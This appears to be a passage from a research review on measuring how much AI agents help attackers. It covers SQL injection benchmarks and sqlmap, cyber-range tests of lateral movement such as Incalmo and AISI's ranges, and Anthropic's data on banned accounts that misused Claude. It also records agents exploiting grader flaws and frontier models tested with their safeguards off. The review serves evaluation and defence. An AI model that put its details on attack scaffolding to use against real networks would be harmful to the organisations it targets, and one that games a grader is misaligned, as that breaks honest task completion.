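A later audit, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), found that the original scoring had been too generous, especially for SQL injection. The grader passed some attacks if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. This overstated performance by 32.5%, which probably means percentage points, since 13 of the 40 tasks is exactly 32.5%. A separate error let agents contact the forbidden address themselves instead of making the server do it.

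### Scores in 2026

Newer models do far better. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, without a description of the flaw or access to the application's source code. Five months later, OpenAI reported in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, that the GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than earlier generations.

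OpenAI measured a model's average success rate on a single attempt, because a reliable attacker spends less and is harder to detect than one that needs many tries. It ran 34 of the 40 tasks. Its security experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward.

OpenAI used version 1.0 of CVE-Bench, which had the two scoring errors that version 2.0 corrected. Those errors seem to have given earlier agents undeserved credit for about 17 tasks. If GPT-5.3-Codex had benefited to the same extent, it would still have solved about 14 of the 34, or 41%, well above GPT-4o's results. This is a rough check, since GPT-5.3-Codex might have benefited more or less than the earlier agents. The vulnerabilities also date from 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

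These scores are also hard to compare with what attackers could already do. Zhu and colleagues used published exploits to reproduce some of the flaws, and OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for the flaws without published exploits.

OpenAI has since released a stronger model, Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates it as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model with that ability should have little trouble with an ordinary SQL injection, but the rating covers hacking in general rather than SQL injection specifically.

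### Open models and repeated attempts

Fan and colleagues tested four open models on the corrected version 2.1. They compared an ordinary agent with one that revises itself. After a failed attempt, the self-revising agent diagnoses what went wrong, rewrites its instructions, tools and notes in several ways, and continues with the most promising versions. The table shows the share of the 40 tasks that each agent solved within 16 attempts.

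| Open model | Ordinary agent, no description | Self-revising agent, no description | Ordinary agent, with description | Self-revising agent, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15% | 25% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 20% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.5% | 27.5% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

These scores show that an attacker using an open model in early 2026 would probably have failed to exploit many published web flaws. The gap between these scores and OpenAI's doesn't measure how far open models were behind, because the tasks, scoring and agents also differed.

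Repeated attempts helped little. Without a description, Kimi-K2.5 solved 18.3% of tasks on an average attempt and 20% at least once in 16 attempts, because it kept solving the same eight tasks and failing on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 18.3% chance on every task, 16 attempts would solve 96% of them. The agent did better only when it changed its approach or had a description to work from.

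One of Fan and colleagues' examples is an SQL injection challenge that only 4.1% of 1,096 teams in a hacking contest had solved. The website never displayed the database's contents, so an attacker had to infer them from small differences in its responses. The first version of the agent missed the relevant signal and wasted its attempts on another idea. A later version found the signal and solved the challenge in 18 steps.

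This is better evidence of useful help than GPT-4's success on a simple flaw, because the agent had to understand how that application behaved. But the researchers chose the example to illustrate their method. The example also doesn't show what the human teams could have done with the same time and tools.

### Tests that score SQL injection separately

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) gives some of the clearest figures on SQL injection. Each of four models attacked the same target 100 times.

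| Model | SQL injection success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 92% | 85% to 96% |
| Claude Sonnet | 69% | 59% to 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 59% to 77% |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 44% | 35% to 54% |

All four models exploited the flaw in some runs, so repeated attempts would help. If runs are independent, even the weakest model would have an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The ranking may reflect persistence as much as knowledge of SQL, because Gemini Flash-Lite either completed the whole attack, which included two other services, or stopped while still exploring the target.

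*AWE* (2026) compared three models on several types of flaw in DVWA, a free application made for practising web attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 did better than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on an SQL injection in which the attacker can't see the database's answers directly. All three did equally well on an easy flaw of another kind, so a test limited to easy flaws would have missed the difference. These results all come from one target, so they don't show how the models would do on a different SQL injection.

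In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), agents had relatively high success with two published SQL injection flaws, especially with detailed guidance. Almost all the models failed on two other kinds of flaw, so an overall score for web attacks would have understated the agents' success at SQL injection.

The same tests were harder when agents had to find the vulnerable application among well-protected ones. No model got past an up-to-date web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests. The firewall result is for web attacks as a group, and it applies only to the models tested, which were older than Astra.

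A single overall score can be misleading, even on defensive benchmarks. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and repair flaws, found that the best agent depended on the programming language and the type of weakness. A company that wants to know whether its model helps with SQL injection should report its SQL injection results separately, with the number of tasks.

### What a free program contributes

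Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues compared an agent with a scanner working alone, which would be the comparison most relevant to public resources. Both gave some agents access to sqlmap, a free program that automates SQL injection, so those agents' scores include whatever sqlmap contributed.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that sqlmap helped a lot. One of the systems they tested was a team of specialised agents, including a SQL injection group that could use sqlmap. Reading the database made up 68% of the team's successes when it had no description of the vulnerability and 30% when it had one. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, had no successes of this kind. The systems also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure sqlmap's effect.

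In one attack on a billing program, the agents chose a page to test, and sqlmap confirmed that it was vulnerable. The supervising agent then told the others to write their own attack instead of continuing with sqlmap, but all 12 of their attempts failed. When they went back to sqlmap, it extracted the data.

For a flaw like this, the free program sqlmap did the technical work, and the model mostly decided where to use it and what to do with the output. A person who knew how to use sqlmap could probably have done the same, perhaps faster. A complete beginner might still have benefited from the model, because sqlmap is of little use to someone who doesn't know where to point it.

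Another of Zhu and colleagues' systems tried sqlmap on most of the tasks but still did much worse than the team. The researchers list poor tool use as a common reason for failure, along with giving up on possible attacks too early and focusing on the wrong target.

The billing flaw was close to a textbook case, which a scanner can handle, but the contest challenge required an understanding of the application. Without a scanner's results on the same tasks, nobody can say what share of the agents' successes a scanner could have matched.

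### Where a person still had to help

*Capability Boundaries of LLM-Assisted Cyberattacks*, a student poster by Campos, Nguyen and colleagues at Texas Christian University, reports a small study in which people carried out attacks with advice from language models. For the SQL injection part, they used DVWA and sqlmap. They rated Gemini 3's help a success and that of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.2 a partial success.

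The main difficulties were handling the login session, which lets a website recognise a user from one request to the next, and coordinating the steps of the attack. The program could already automate the injection, so people spent their effort getting the program to work with the application.

The students conclude that language models speed up attackers' work and lower the barrier to entry, but don't replace human expertise. The poster doesn't report the number of trials, how long they took, or any results for people working without AI, so it can't support the claims about speed or the barrier to entry. Its more limited finding is still useful, because a novice could easily get stuck on a login session. An agent that runs the commands itself and sees the errors might get past that problem without help.

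### From an agent's score to a person's uplift

To use an agent's score to estimate how much the agent would help a person, a researcher also needs to know how often that person could get the agent to work and how often they would have succeeded with free tools instead.

The invented figures below are for a novice who can use sqlmap on simple websites.

| | Textbook flaws | Flaws that need an understanding of the application |
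|---|---|---|
| Success with free tools | 80% | 5% |
| Success with an agent as well | 90% | 50% |
| Uplift | 10 points | 45 points |

If 80% of a benchmark's tasks are textbook flaws, the novice solves 82% of all the tasks with the agent and 65% without it, an uplift of 17 points. If only 20% are textbook flaws, the novice solves 58% with the agent and 20% without it, an uplift of 38 points. The uplift is more than twice as large on the benchmark with the lower score. OpenAI's high scores on relatively straightforward flaws could therefore mean either a large or a small benefit to attackers, depending on how many of those flaws a person could exploit with free tools.

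The agent would get the same score if its user were a beginner who can't operate sqlmap, but it could give that user much more help with textbook flaws than it would give someone who can.

Inferring uplift from an agent's score is easiest to justify when the agent needs only a simple instruction and neither free programs nor most people could exploit the flaw. RAND's repeat met the first condition and, for the harder chains, nearly met the second. Among the SQL injection tests, the contest challenge comes closest to meeting both, but it is a single example.

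Researchers could improve the evidence with little effort by running sqlmap alone on every SQL injection task in a benchmark and reporting the agent's success separately for the tasks on which sqlmap failed. They would still need a trial with novices to measure how much the agent helps people who can't use sqlmap, and that help might be most of the uplift.

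## Tests of lateral movement in simulated networks

To test lateral movement, researchers build a simulated network, called a cyber range, and decide which accounts, passwords and flaws connect one machine to the next. In early 2025, models failed almost completely in these networks unless researchers gave them special software. By December 2026, the best models could take over a fairly well-protected network without human help.

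These results are good evidence that agents have become better at long attacks. They are weaker evidence about lateral movement, because most researchers score the attack as a whole, and weaker still about uplift, because hardly anyone has tested what a person or a free program could do in the same network.

### What a range measures

The number of machines in a simulated network is a poor guide to how much lateral movement it requires. An attacker that can reach all 25 machines in a network directly can take over each one without moving between them. If the machines instead form a chain in which each holds the password for the next, getting from the first to the last takes 24 moves. Even those moves may demonstrate only one skill, because an agent that has worked out the first move can often repeat the method for the rest.

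Results also depend on where the agent starts. An agent that starts outside the network has to break in first, so it may fail without ever attempting lateral movement. Starting it on a compromised machine, or with an employee's password, lets it attempt lateral movement immediately.

Researchers also score attempts differently. Full compromise usually means that the agent reached every target, such as a set of confidential files, and partial compromise means that it reached at least one. Some researchers instead count the steps an agent completes, which distinguishes an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that failed at the start.

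The average number of steps completed may still not show where an agent gets stuck. Suppose two agents each average 16 steps out of 32. One stops at step 16 every time, while the other stops at step 4 in half its attempts and at step 28 in the rest. The averages don't show that the first agent has one obstacle and the second has two, or whether any of those obstacles involves lateral movement.

### The Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic study

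Most earlier tests of AI attacks had involved a single machine. Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, built ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. They based one on the network of Equifax, a credit agency that had suffered a huge data breach, and another on the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company. Others had simpler layouts, including a chain in which each machine held credentials for the next.

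The models started outside the network, on a computer with standard attack tools. They knew the network's external addresses and had to steal files or reach important machines. Three models wrote their own commands and made five attempts at each network, or 150 attempts in all. The only attempt that achieved anything was by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stole 1 of the 25 files in a chain network.

The researchers also tried PentestGPT, which suggests steps for a person to carry out. One researcher typed in its commands without adding any expertise and reached no targets in three attempts at each network. This is the closest the study came to testing a novice with a chatbot, although a real novice might have searched the web when the advice stopped working.

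The models did far better with Incalmo, a layer of software between the model and the network. The model chooses from a few general tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out, and Incalmo works out the commands, runs them and reports the result. It also keeps a record of what the attacker has found and can suggest routes to a target. According to Anthropic's summary, models using Incalmo fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four others. Those totals combine six models, whose results differed.

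In an expanded version of the study, Singer and colleagues compared Incalmo with the best of the agents that wrote their own commands. Both used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts at each of 40 networks, with up to 75 minutes per attempt. The targets were important files in ten networks and control of important machines in the other 30.

| Result | Networks without Incalmo | Networks with Incalmo |
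|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one target in at least one attempt | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Reached at least one target in all five attempts | 0 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Reached at least half the targets, counting all attempts together | 0 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Reached every target, counting all attempts together | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

The measure in the first row is lenient because it requires only one success in five attempts. But Incalmo reached a target every time in 28 networks, so luck over repeated attempts can't explain most of its advantage. The last row better shows how thoroughly it could take over a network, and Incalmo did not meet that measure in 31 of the 40 networks.

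Incalmo was also cheap to run, with the most expensive attempt costing around $15. In the network based on Equifax, an agent copied the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these networks in mind, and that an attacker would have to add more tools to threaten real networks. The flaws in the simulated networks were all publicly known, and nobody was defending them against the attacks.

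### Planning an attack and carrying it out

Singer and colleagues compared the agents' logs with attacks that would have worked. In the networks they analysed, between 47% and 90% of the tasks that the best command-writing agent attempted were irrelevant. For instance, it guessed passwords or attacked services with no flaw to exploit. PentestGPT sometimes tried to hide its tracks on the attacker's own computer.

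The agent also used incorrect commands for 6% to 41% of useful tasks. Such mistakes hinder an attack more in a network than on a single machine, because an agent that fails to take over a web server never finds the password stored there and so cannot identify the other machines it could have reached.

One of the researchers' experiments suggests that the models had trouble choosing and ordering the many small actions in an attack, as well as writing the commands for them. The researchers replaced Incalmo's general tasks with a menu of 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or using a particular exploit. The models no longer had to write the commands themselves and could still consult Incalmo's records and suggested routes, but none of ten models reached a target in any of ten networks.

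Keeping track of information was part of the difficulty. A password found on one machine may become useful only much later, when the agent discovers another machine that accepts it. In one attempt, an agent ran 108 commands, one of which returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think long records like this probably made it harder for the models to keep to a plan. When they removed the models' access to Incalmo's records and suggested routes but kept the general tasks, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks.

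Incalmo didn't remove every weakness in planning. In the three networks where the agent failed, it needed to scan from outside and then again from a machine inside. The models didn't seem to account for the fact that a second scan from a new position could reveal different machines. Missing this makes lateral movement difficult, because attackers take over a machine largely to see and reach what was hidden before.

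The researchers also tested how well a model could do each task without Incalmo's ready-made code. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned attacks on three networks and wrote the commands for all five kinds of task, it reached no targets. It reached at least one target in each network when it wrote the commands only for lateral movement and ordinary code did the rest. The researchers found the model promising at four of the five tasks, all except searching a compromised machine for useful information. This suggests that the model had more trouble finding a password than using one.

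The experiment comes close to isolating lateral movement, but Incalmo defines the term more broadly than MITRE does. In the attack on the Equifax network, the same part of the software broke into the first web server from outside and later used stolen credentials to enter the databases. By the usual definition, only the second step is lateral movement. The test also covered only three networks, and the model could rely on Incalmo to keep control of each machine it had taken over.

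### The Last Ones

AISI's ranges are better suited to studying movement inside a network, because the agent starts after the initial break-in. The best known is The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company. According to The Decoder, the attack runs from reconnaissance to full takeover across several machines and network segments, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it. The models' results improved quickly in 2026.

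| Model | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

The first two results come from AISI's April tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. The other two are in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It also reports that the later version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that range before.

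Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's reliability. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the later version was better.

A small improvement at each step can also have a large effect on a range this long. If an agent had the same independent chance of success at each of 32 steps, it would need to succeed 96.3% of the time at each one to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. Real steps aren't equally hard, and an agent can often retry one, but the calculation shows why a model might go from never finishing to finishing often by making fewer mistakes, without learning anything new about lateral movement.

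### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which it says in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has no planted route for an attacker. An agent in this range has to find a route that the designers didn't know about, whereas in The Last Ones it can succeed by finding a weakness they built in.

The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate Active Directory systems for the company's general business, its management and its research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The agent started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers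 in the research network.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test. Two did, with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut short its one other attempt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

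GPT-6.2 Astra was reliable on this network, succeeding in all 12 attempts, though that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The result is less clear as evidence of lateral movement. AISI had meant the agents to take over machines at the edge of the network before they could reach the protected systems inside, but a misconfigured router let them contact those systems directly from their starting machine. AISI says the agents effectively began with an assumed compromise, though without passwords. The test therefore left out the move from the edge of the network to its interior, which segmentation is supposed to prevent.

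The agents' most impressive work also went beyond ordinary lateral movement. AISI reports that they formed and tested hypotheses about the protected services, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This took knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. Many real intruders move by finding a password and trying it elsewhere, which takes much less original research. The designers had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well with the simulation. The network might have been harder to take over with it on.

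AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and run the test from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If a model succeeds from inside but fails from outside, the obstacle is getting into the network. The results would be more useful if AISI also reported how many machines the agent had to take over.

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the test itself doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had similarly found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range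 of targets, but had no success against fully hardened ones. AISI's and Irregular's evaluations don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the router mistake made AISI's network easier to attack than its designers intended.

### Separating movement from the rest of the attack

One agent can be better than another at finishing a cyber range yet worse at lateral movement. In an invented example, two agents each attack the same network 100 times.

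| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that find a usable password | 40 | 90 |
| Attempts that then reach a second machine | 36 | 54 |
| Attempts that finish the attack | 18 | 45 |

Agent B finishes the whole attack two and a half times as often as agent A (bottom row), which makes it more dangerous overall in this network. But when the agents have a password, agent A reaches a second machine in 90% of attempts and agent B in 60%. Agent A might therefore be more useful to attackers who already had a password, perhaps bought from another criminal.

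Even comparing the 90% and 60% isn't perfectly fair because, as with the later questions in RAND's trial, the results depend on which attempts got that far and how. Starting both agents on the same machine with the same password would solve this. Researchers could then repeat the test with different obstacles, such as a password that works only on some machines or a server that is visible only from one part of the network.

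AISI already records enough to do some of this. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reproduces a chart of AISI's results on The Last Ones that groups the 32 steps into milestones, the ninth of which is full takeover. For each step that requires moving to another machine, AISI could report how many attempts reached it and how many completed it. This would take almost no extra work, since the attempts have already taken place.

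Scores on single tasks can be a poor guide to how models perform across a whole network. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's individual network attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, but on Zero Energy, which tests a whole network, Astra succeeded every time and Sol never did. The gap was wider there partly because errors accumulate and partly because Zero Energy called for research that a short task may not need. Irregular's category also covers network attacks in general, so its scores don't isolate movement between machines.

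Studies of Active Directory could be especially relevant, since attackers who control its accounts can often log in to many computers. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) let an agent attack a realistic Active Directory test network from the inside, as if it had already broken in. The agent compromised accounts, which is an important step towards lateral movement but isn't the same thing, because a stolen account may give access to nothing new if it belongs to a receptionist, or to every server if it belongs to an administrator. To measure lateral movement, a researcher would have to record which additional machines each stolen account gave access to and whether the agent used them.

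### What free tools could do in the same network

None of the studies above included a fair trial of how much an agent helps people with lateral movement. In such a trial, a control group without an agent would start on the same compromised machine as the people with one, and would have search engines, administrators' manuals, published exploits and free tools for exploring networks. Help Net Security notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker.

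Singer and colleagues ran one comparison without AI. They tested Caldera, a free program from MITRE that automates simulated attacks, and found that it often attacked the computer it was running from and made no substantial progress. This shows that Incalmo could do something that at least one free program couldn't, which is more than most studies of SQL injection agents have established. But Caldera is a weak stand-in for a person with free tools, because even an inexperienced attacker would soon notice that they were attacking their own computer.

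Another useful comparison would keep Incalmo but replace the language model with a few lines of ordinary code. Incalmo already records what the attacker knows, lists possible routes and carries out each task, so the code could simply try the routes in order. If it reached nearly as many targets as the language model, Incalmo and the free exploits it uses would explain most of the model's success.

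All ten models that Singer and colleagues tried with the Incalmo software, including small and inexpensive ones, reached targets in six to nine of the ten networks. The small models could reach every target in five of the networks, while larger models without Incalmo never reached every target in any network. The choice of model mattered much less than the software around it. An attacker would still benefit from combining a model with Incalmo, but these results suggest that a developer who restricted only the most capable models would do little to prevent this kind of attack.

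The only human comparison for The Last Ones is AISI's estimate that experts would need 20 hours, which doesn't show how far a novice with free tools would get.

The missing comparison matters less for Zero Energy. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route to the target when they examined the design. Reviewing a design is different from attacking the network for 15 hours, and the reviewers didn't know about the router mistake. Still, if specialists didn't see a way through, very few novices with a search engine would find one. Almost any success a novice had with an agent would then be uplift, provided they could get an equally capable model without safeguards.

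Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open models to reach this level during 2027. After that, a new closed model might take over networks as reliably as GPT-6.2 Astra did and still add little to what attackers could do without it.

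## What an AI company's records of banned accounts show

AI companies can see some of the kinds of help real attackers look for, because their customers' requests pass through their systems. Tests in simulated networks don't provide this information, because they measure what an agent can do when researchers tell it to attack.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis is good evidence of which steps these users wanted help with, but it is poor evidence of how much Claude helped them, because nobody knows what they would have managed without it.

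### What the banned users wanted

The researchers summarised each account's activity, picked out the attack techniques in the summary and labelled them using the MITRE catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics in the version of the catalogue they used. An account can appear in several rows of the table.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
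| Developing tools and malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, and fewer than 12 used it to log in to other machines through remote services, one of the most familiar methods. Attacks on Active Directory were also uncommon. In *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) conclude that attackers still use AI mostly to build tools on their own machines, where a victim can't see it. They work for Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting attackers, but their conclusion fits the table.

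Lateral movement made up an even smaller share of the observations, 0.7%, or roughly 100. This figure is less informative than the share of accounts. The average account had about 17 observations and the median account used 16 different techniques, which suggests that the researchers counted each technique once per account. If so, using Claude to move through twenty machines in the same way would add one observation, while disguising a single program in four ways could add four. The share would then depend partly on how finely MITRE divides each tactic into techniques.

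Several reasons could explain why so few accounts used Claude for lateral movement. Many attackers never get into a network, and those who do may already have tools for moving through it. Some may have asked Claude to write malware that spreads by itself, which the researchers could have recorded as malware development. The models of the time may also have been too unreliable, as they were in the Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic tests, so attackers may have stopped asking them for help.

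### Why SQL injection can't be counted

MITRE's catalogue puts SQL injection under its broad label for attacks on public-facing applications, and Guru and colleagues give no figure even for that label.

The closest figure is in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security incidents by Verizon, the American telecommunications company. Anthropic gave Verizon an earlier version of its data, covering 793 accounts. Verizon found 837 cases in which these accounts used AI for an initial access technique, and 32% of those cases (about 268) involved exploiting vulnerabilities. SQL injection could make up most of the 268 or hardly any. The 268 may also exclude some SQL injection cases, since a request to write an SQL injection tool could count as developing a capability instead.

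Verizon's vocabulary for describing incidents lists SQL injection separately. But the Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes a translation from that vocabulary to MITRE's, and it links SQL injection to the same MITRE technique as attacks on badly configured systems. An analyst therefore can't tell from the MITRE label alone whether an attack was an SQL injection. Anthropic could probably still count the SQL injection cases by searching the account summaries it wrote before adding the labels.

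### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Malicious intent, technical skill, evidence from threat intelligence, attempts to avoid Anthropic's detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the user's way of accessing it is |
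| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences, based on automated classifiers and investigators' judgement |

"Vulnerability" here refers to Claude, not to the victim's computers. Accounts get the most points for access if they use Claude Code or the API, which lets other software send requests to the model, because both make it easier to automate an attack. Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools.

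Security specialists traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero on any of them makes the risk zero. Suppose an account gets 30 points for threat, 28 for vulnerability and zero for impact, because there is no sign that its malware has affected anyone. Multiplying these gives a score of zero. Anthropic adds them instead, which gives 58, more than the average for accounts that used Claude for lateral movement.

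Addition makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, since it wants to stop a malware author before anyone uses the malware. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The scores also don't measure uplift, because the formula doesn't subtract what the user could have done with a search engine and free tools. So when they write that the users who got the most uplift weren't necessarily the most skilled, they are describing the users with the highest scores.

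### Why lateral movement goes with a high score

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk account.

The scoring method probably explains some of this gap. Someone moving through a victim's network has usually already broken in, which shows malicious intent and makes serious consequences more likely. Lateral movement also tends to take more expertise than writing a simple malicious program. Intent, likely consequences and expertise can each add points, so an account used for lateral movement would tend to score highly even if Claude had contributed little.

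Guru and colleagues tested for one form of this circularity by removing technical skill from the score. The ranking of accounts hardly changed (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order), and the top six kept their places, so the skill grades don't determine the ranking. The test doesn't rule out circularity in the remaining parts of the score, which are intent, the model's contribution and impact. Two scores that share most of their points will usually rank accounts similarly.

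A more convincing test would compare the scores with an independent measure, such as the number of confirmed victims. Even without that test, lateral movement may be a useful warning sign for Anthropic's investigators, because it only has to identify dangerous users, whether or not AI made them dangerous.

About 80% of the banned accounts misused Claude Code, and the risk score gives extra points for doing so. Yet Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between users of only the chatbot, only the API or only coding tools. Unless the extra points are few, chatbot users must have scored higher on something else, perhaps because they had to do something unusually serious before Anthropic noticed and banned them. The similar scores therefore don't show that a chatbot helps an attacker as much as an agent does.

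### Whether attackers became more dangerous

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. Anthropic's shorter summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), more cautiously describes the evidence as "consistent with" AI raising the threat from attackers.

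The rise is too large to be due to chance. If each half of the year had 416 accounts, the 95% interval for the increase would run from about 16 to 29 percentage points. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in its version of the data (at most seven) were at high or critical risk, so most of the rise in accounts at "medium risk or above" was from low to medium.

A modest change in scores could have caused the increase. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding about six points to every score would raise the share above the threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%. The average score in each half of the year would show whether this happened, but Guru and colleagues don't report it.

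They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. In an invented example, 1,000 people misuse Claude in each half of the year, 700 at low risk and 300 at medium risk. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20% of each group, so it bans 140 low-risk and 60 medium-risk accounts, and 30% of the banned accounts are medium-risk. Its investigators then get better at recognising medium-risk users and catch half of them in the second half. Anthropic now bans 150 medium-risk accounts and again bans 140 low-risk ones, so the medium-risk share rises to 52%, although the attackers haven't changed.

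The selection of cases could have a similar effect. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because it had enough detail to label their techniques. Someone who worked with Claude for weeks was probably more likely to qualify than someone who asked a few questions about SQL injection and left. If investigators kept fuller records later in the year, they could also have found more reasons to score accounts highly.

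Grading by Claude adds another uncertainty. When someone uses Claude Code, the model chooses many of the commands, so a beginner with a strong model may look like an expert. The same beginner could have received a higher grade as the models improved. Anthropic could check for this by asking human specialists to grade a sample of accounts without knowing when each was active. The part of the score for what the model can enable may also have risen as Claude improved. That would reflect a real change in what Claude could do for an attacker, but not necessarily in what attackers achieved.

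Guru and colleagues say the growth was concentrated among accounts that used Claude for particularly harmful activities, including lateral movement. Even if all 54 of those accounts had been active in the second half of the year and had reached medium risk only because of lateral movement, they would explain at most about 13 of the 22.6 percentage points. Guru and colleagues also report that the small share of activity in the later stages of attacks remained stable.

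There were some signs of a shift towards work inside networks. Identifying the accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while developing tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If 20% of banned accounts had used a technique at first, an 8.9% relative increase would bring the share to only 21.8%, but an increase of 8.9 points would bring it to 28.9%.

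Anthropic also argues that AI can now carry out work inside a network for people who don't know how to do it themselves. The least skilled users in its data averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. This is weak evidence that AI closed a gap between them, because there is no matching figure from before these users had AI. A single malicious program can also account for several techniques if it disguises itself, turns off security software and collects files. The stronger claim in the title of Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* would need evidence that those hackers succeeded and that they couldn't have done so before.

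Guru and colleagues think the number of techniques will matter less than how attackers connect them. Their main example is a 2025 espionage campaign that received the maximum score of 100, although it used no more techniques than many medium-risk accounts. MITRE's catalogue has no label for an agent that links the steps of an attack by itself, so the counts can't show how often this happened.

### How common the techniques already were

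Verizon used the data to check whether attackers were asking AI for help with rare techniques or familiar ones. MITRE lists known malware and hacking tools along with the techniques each one uses, so Verizon counted how many of these programs used each technique in Anthropic's data. The median was 55 programs. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by one known program or none.

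Verizon concludes that AI mainly helped attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. If many programs can already do something, AI is less likely to give attackers an entirely new ability. But it could still help novices who can't use those programs, such as sqlmap. Some malware on MITRE's list may also never have been available to the public.

The figures are even less informative about lateral movement alone. It made up such a small share of the observations that every case could have involved a rare technique without pushing the total above 2.5%. That is unlikely, because attackers have long had tools for moving between machines, but a separate count for lateral movement would show whether it happened.

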